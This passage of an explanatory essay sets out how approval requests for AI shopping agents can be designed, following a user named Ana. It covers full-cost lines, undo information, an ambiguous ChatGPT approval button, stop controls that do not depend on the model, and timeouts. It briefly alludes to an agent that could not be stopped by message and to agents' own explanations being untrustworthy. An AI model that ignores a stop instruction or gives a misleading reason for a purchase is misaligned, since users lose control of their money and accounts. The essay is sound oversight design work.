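```

The service and account lines would reveal a lookalike shop or a second account. Tom's Guide recommends showing the full cost because a low price can leave out shipping or the start of a subscription. Ana can use the line on undoing the order to judge how carefully she needs to check. If returns are impossible, the request should state that plainly.

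Ordinary software, not a model, should fill in these lines from the pending order, as on AP2's trusted surface. Any reason the agent gives should appear separately, labelled as the agent's own explanation.

The buttons on an approval request need as much care as its text. ChatGPT's approval card may offer "Allow low-risk actions", which approves the current action and also permits future ones through the same account. A person in a hurry could easily think it approves only the current action. It would be clearer if one button approved only that action and a separate screen offered any lasting permission, with its limits and an expiry date.

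Ana's instruction "Don't order" should block the purchase by every route until she gives a new one. She also needs the kind of stop button Yue lacked, one that works from her phone and cuts off the agent's access directly, without relying on the model to read a message.

Ana may not answer. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the person cancels. That would suit a change to a draft shopping list. A request to open an account or send a prescription should expire if Ana doesn't respond, even if that delays her lenses by a day.
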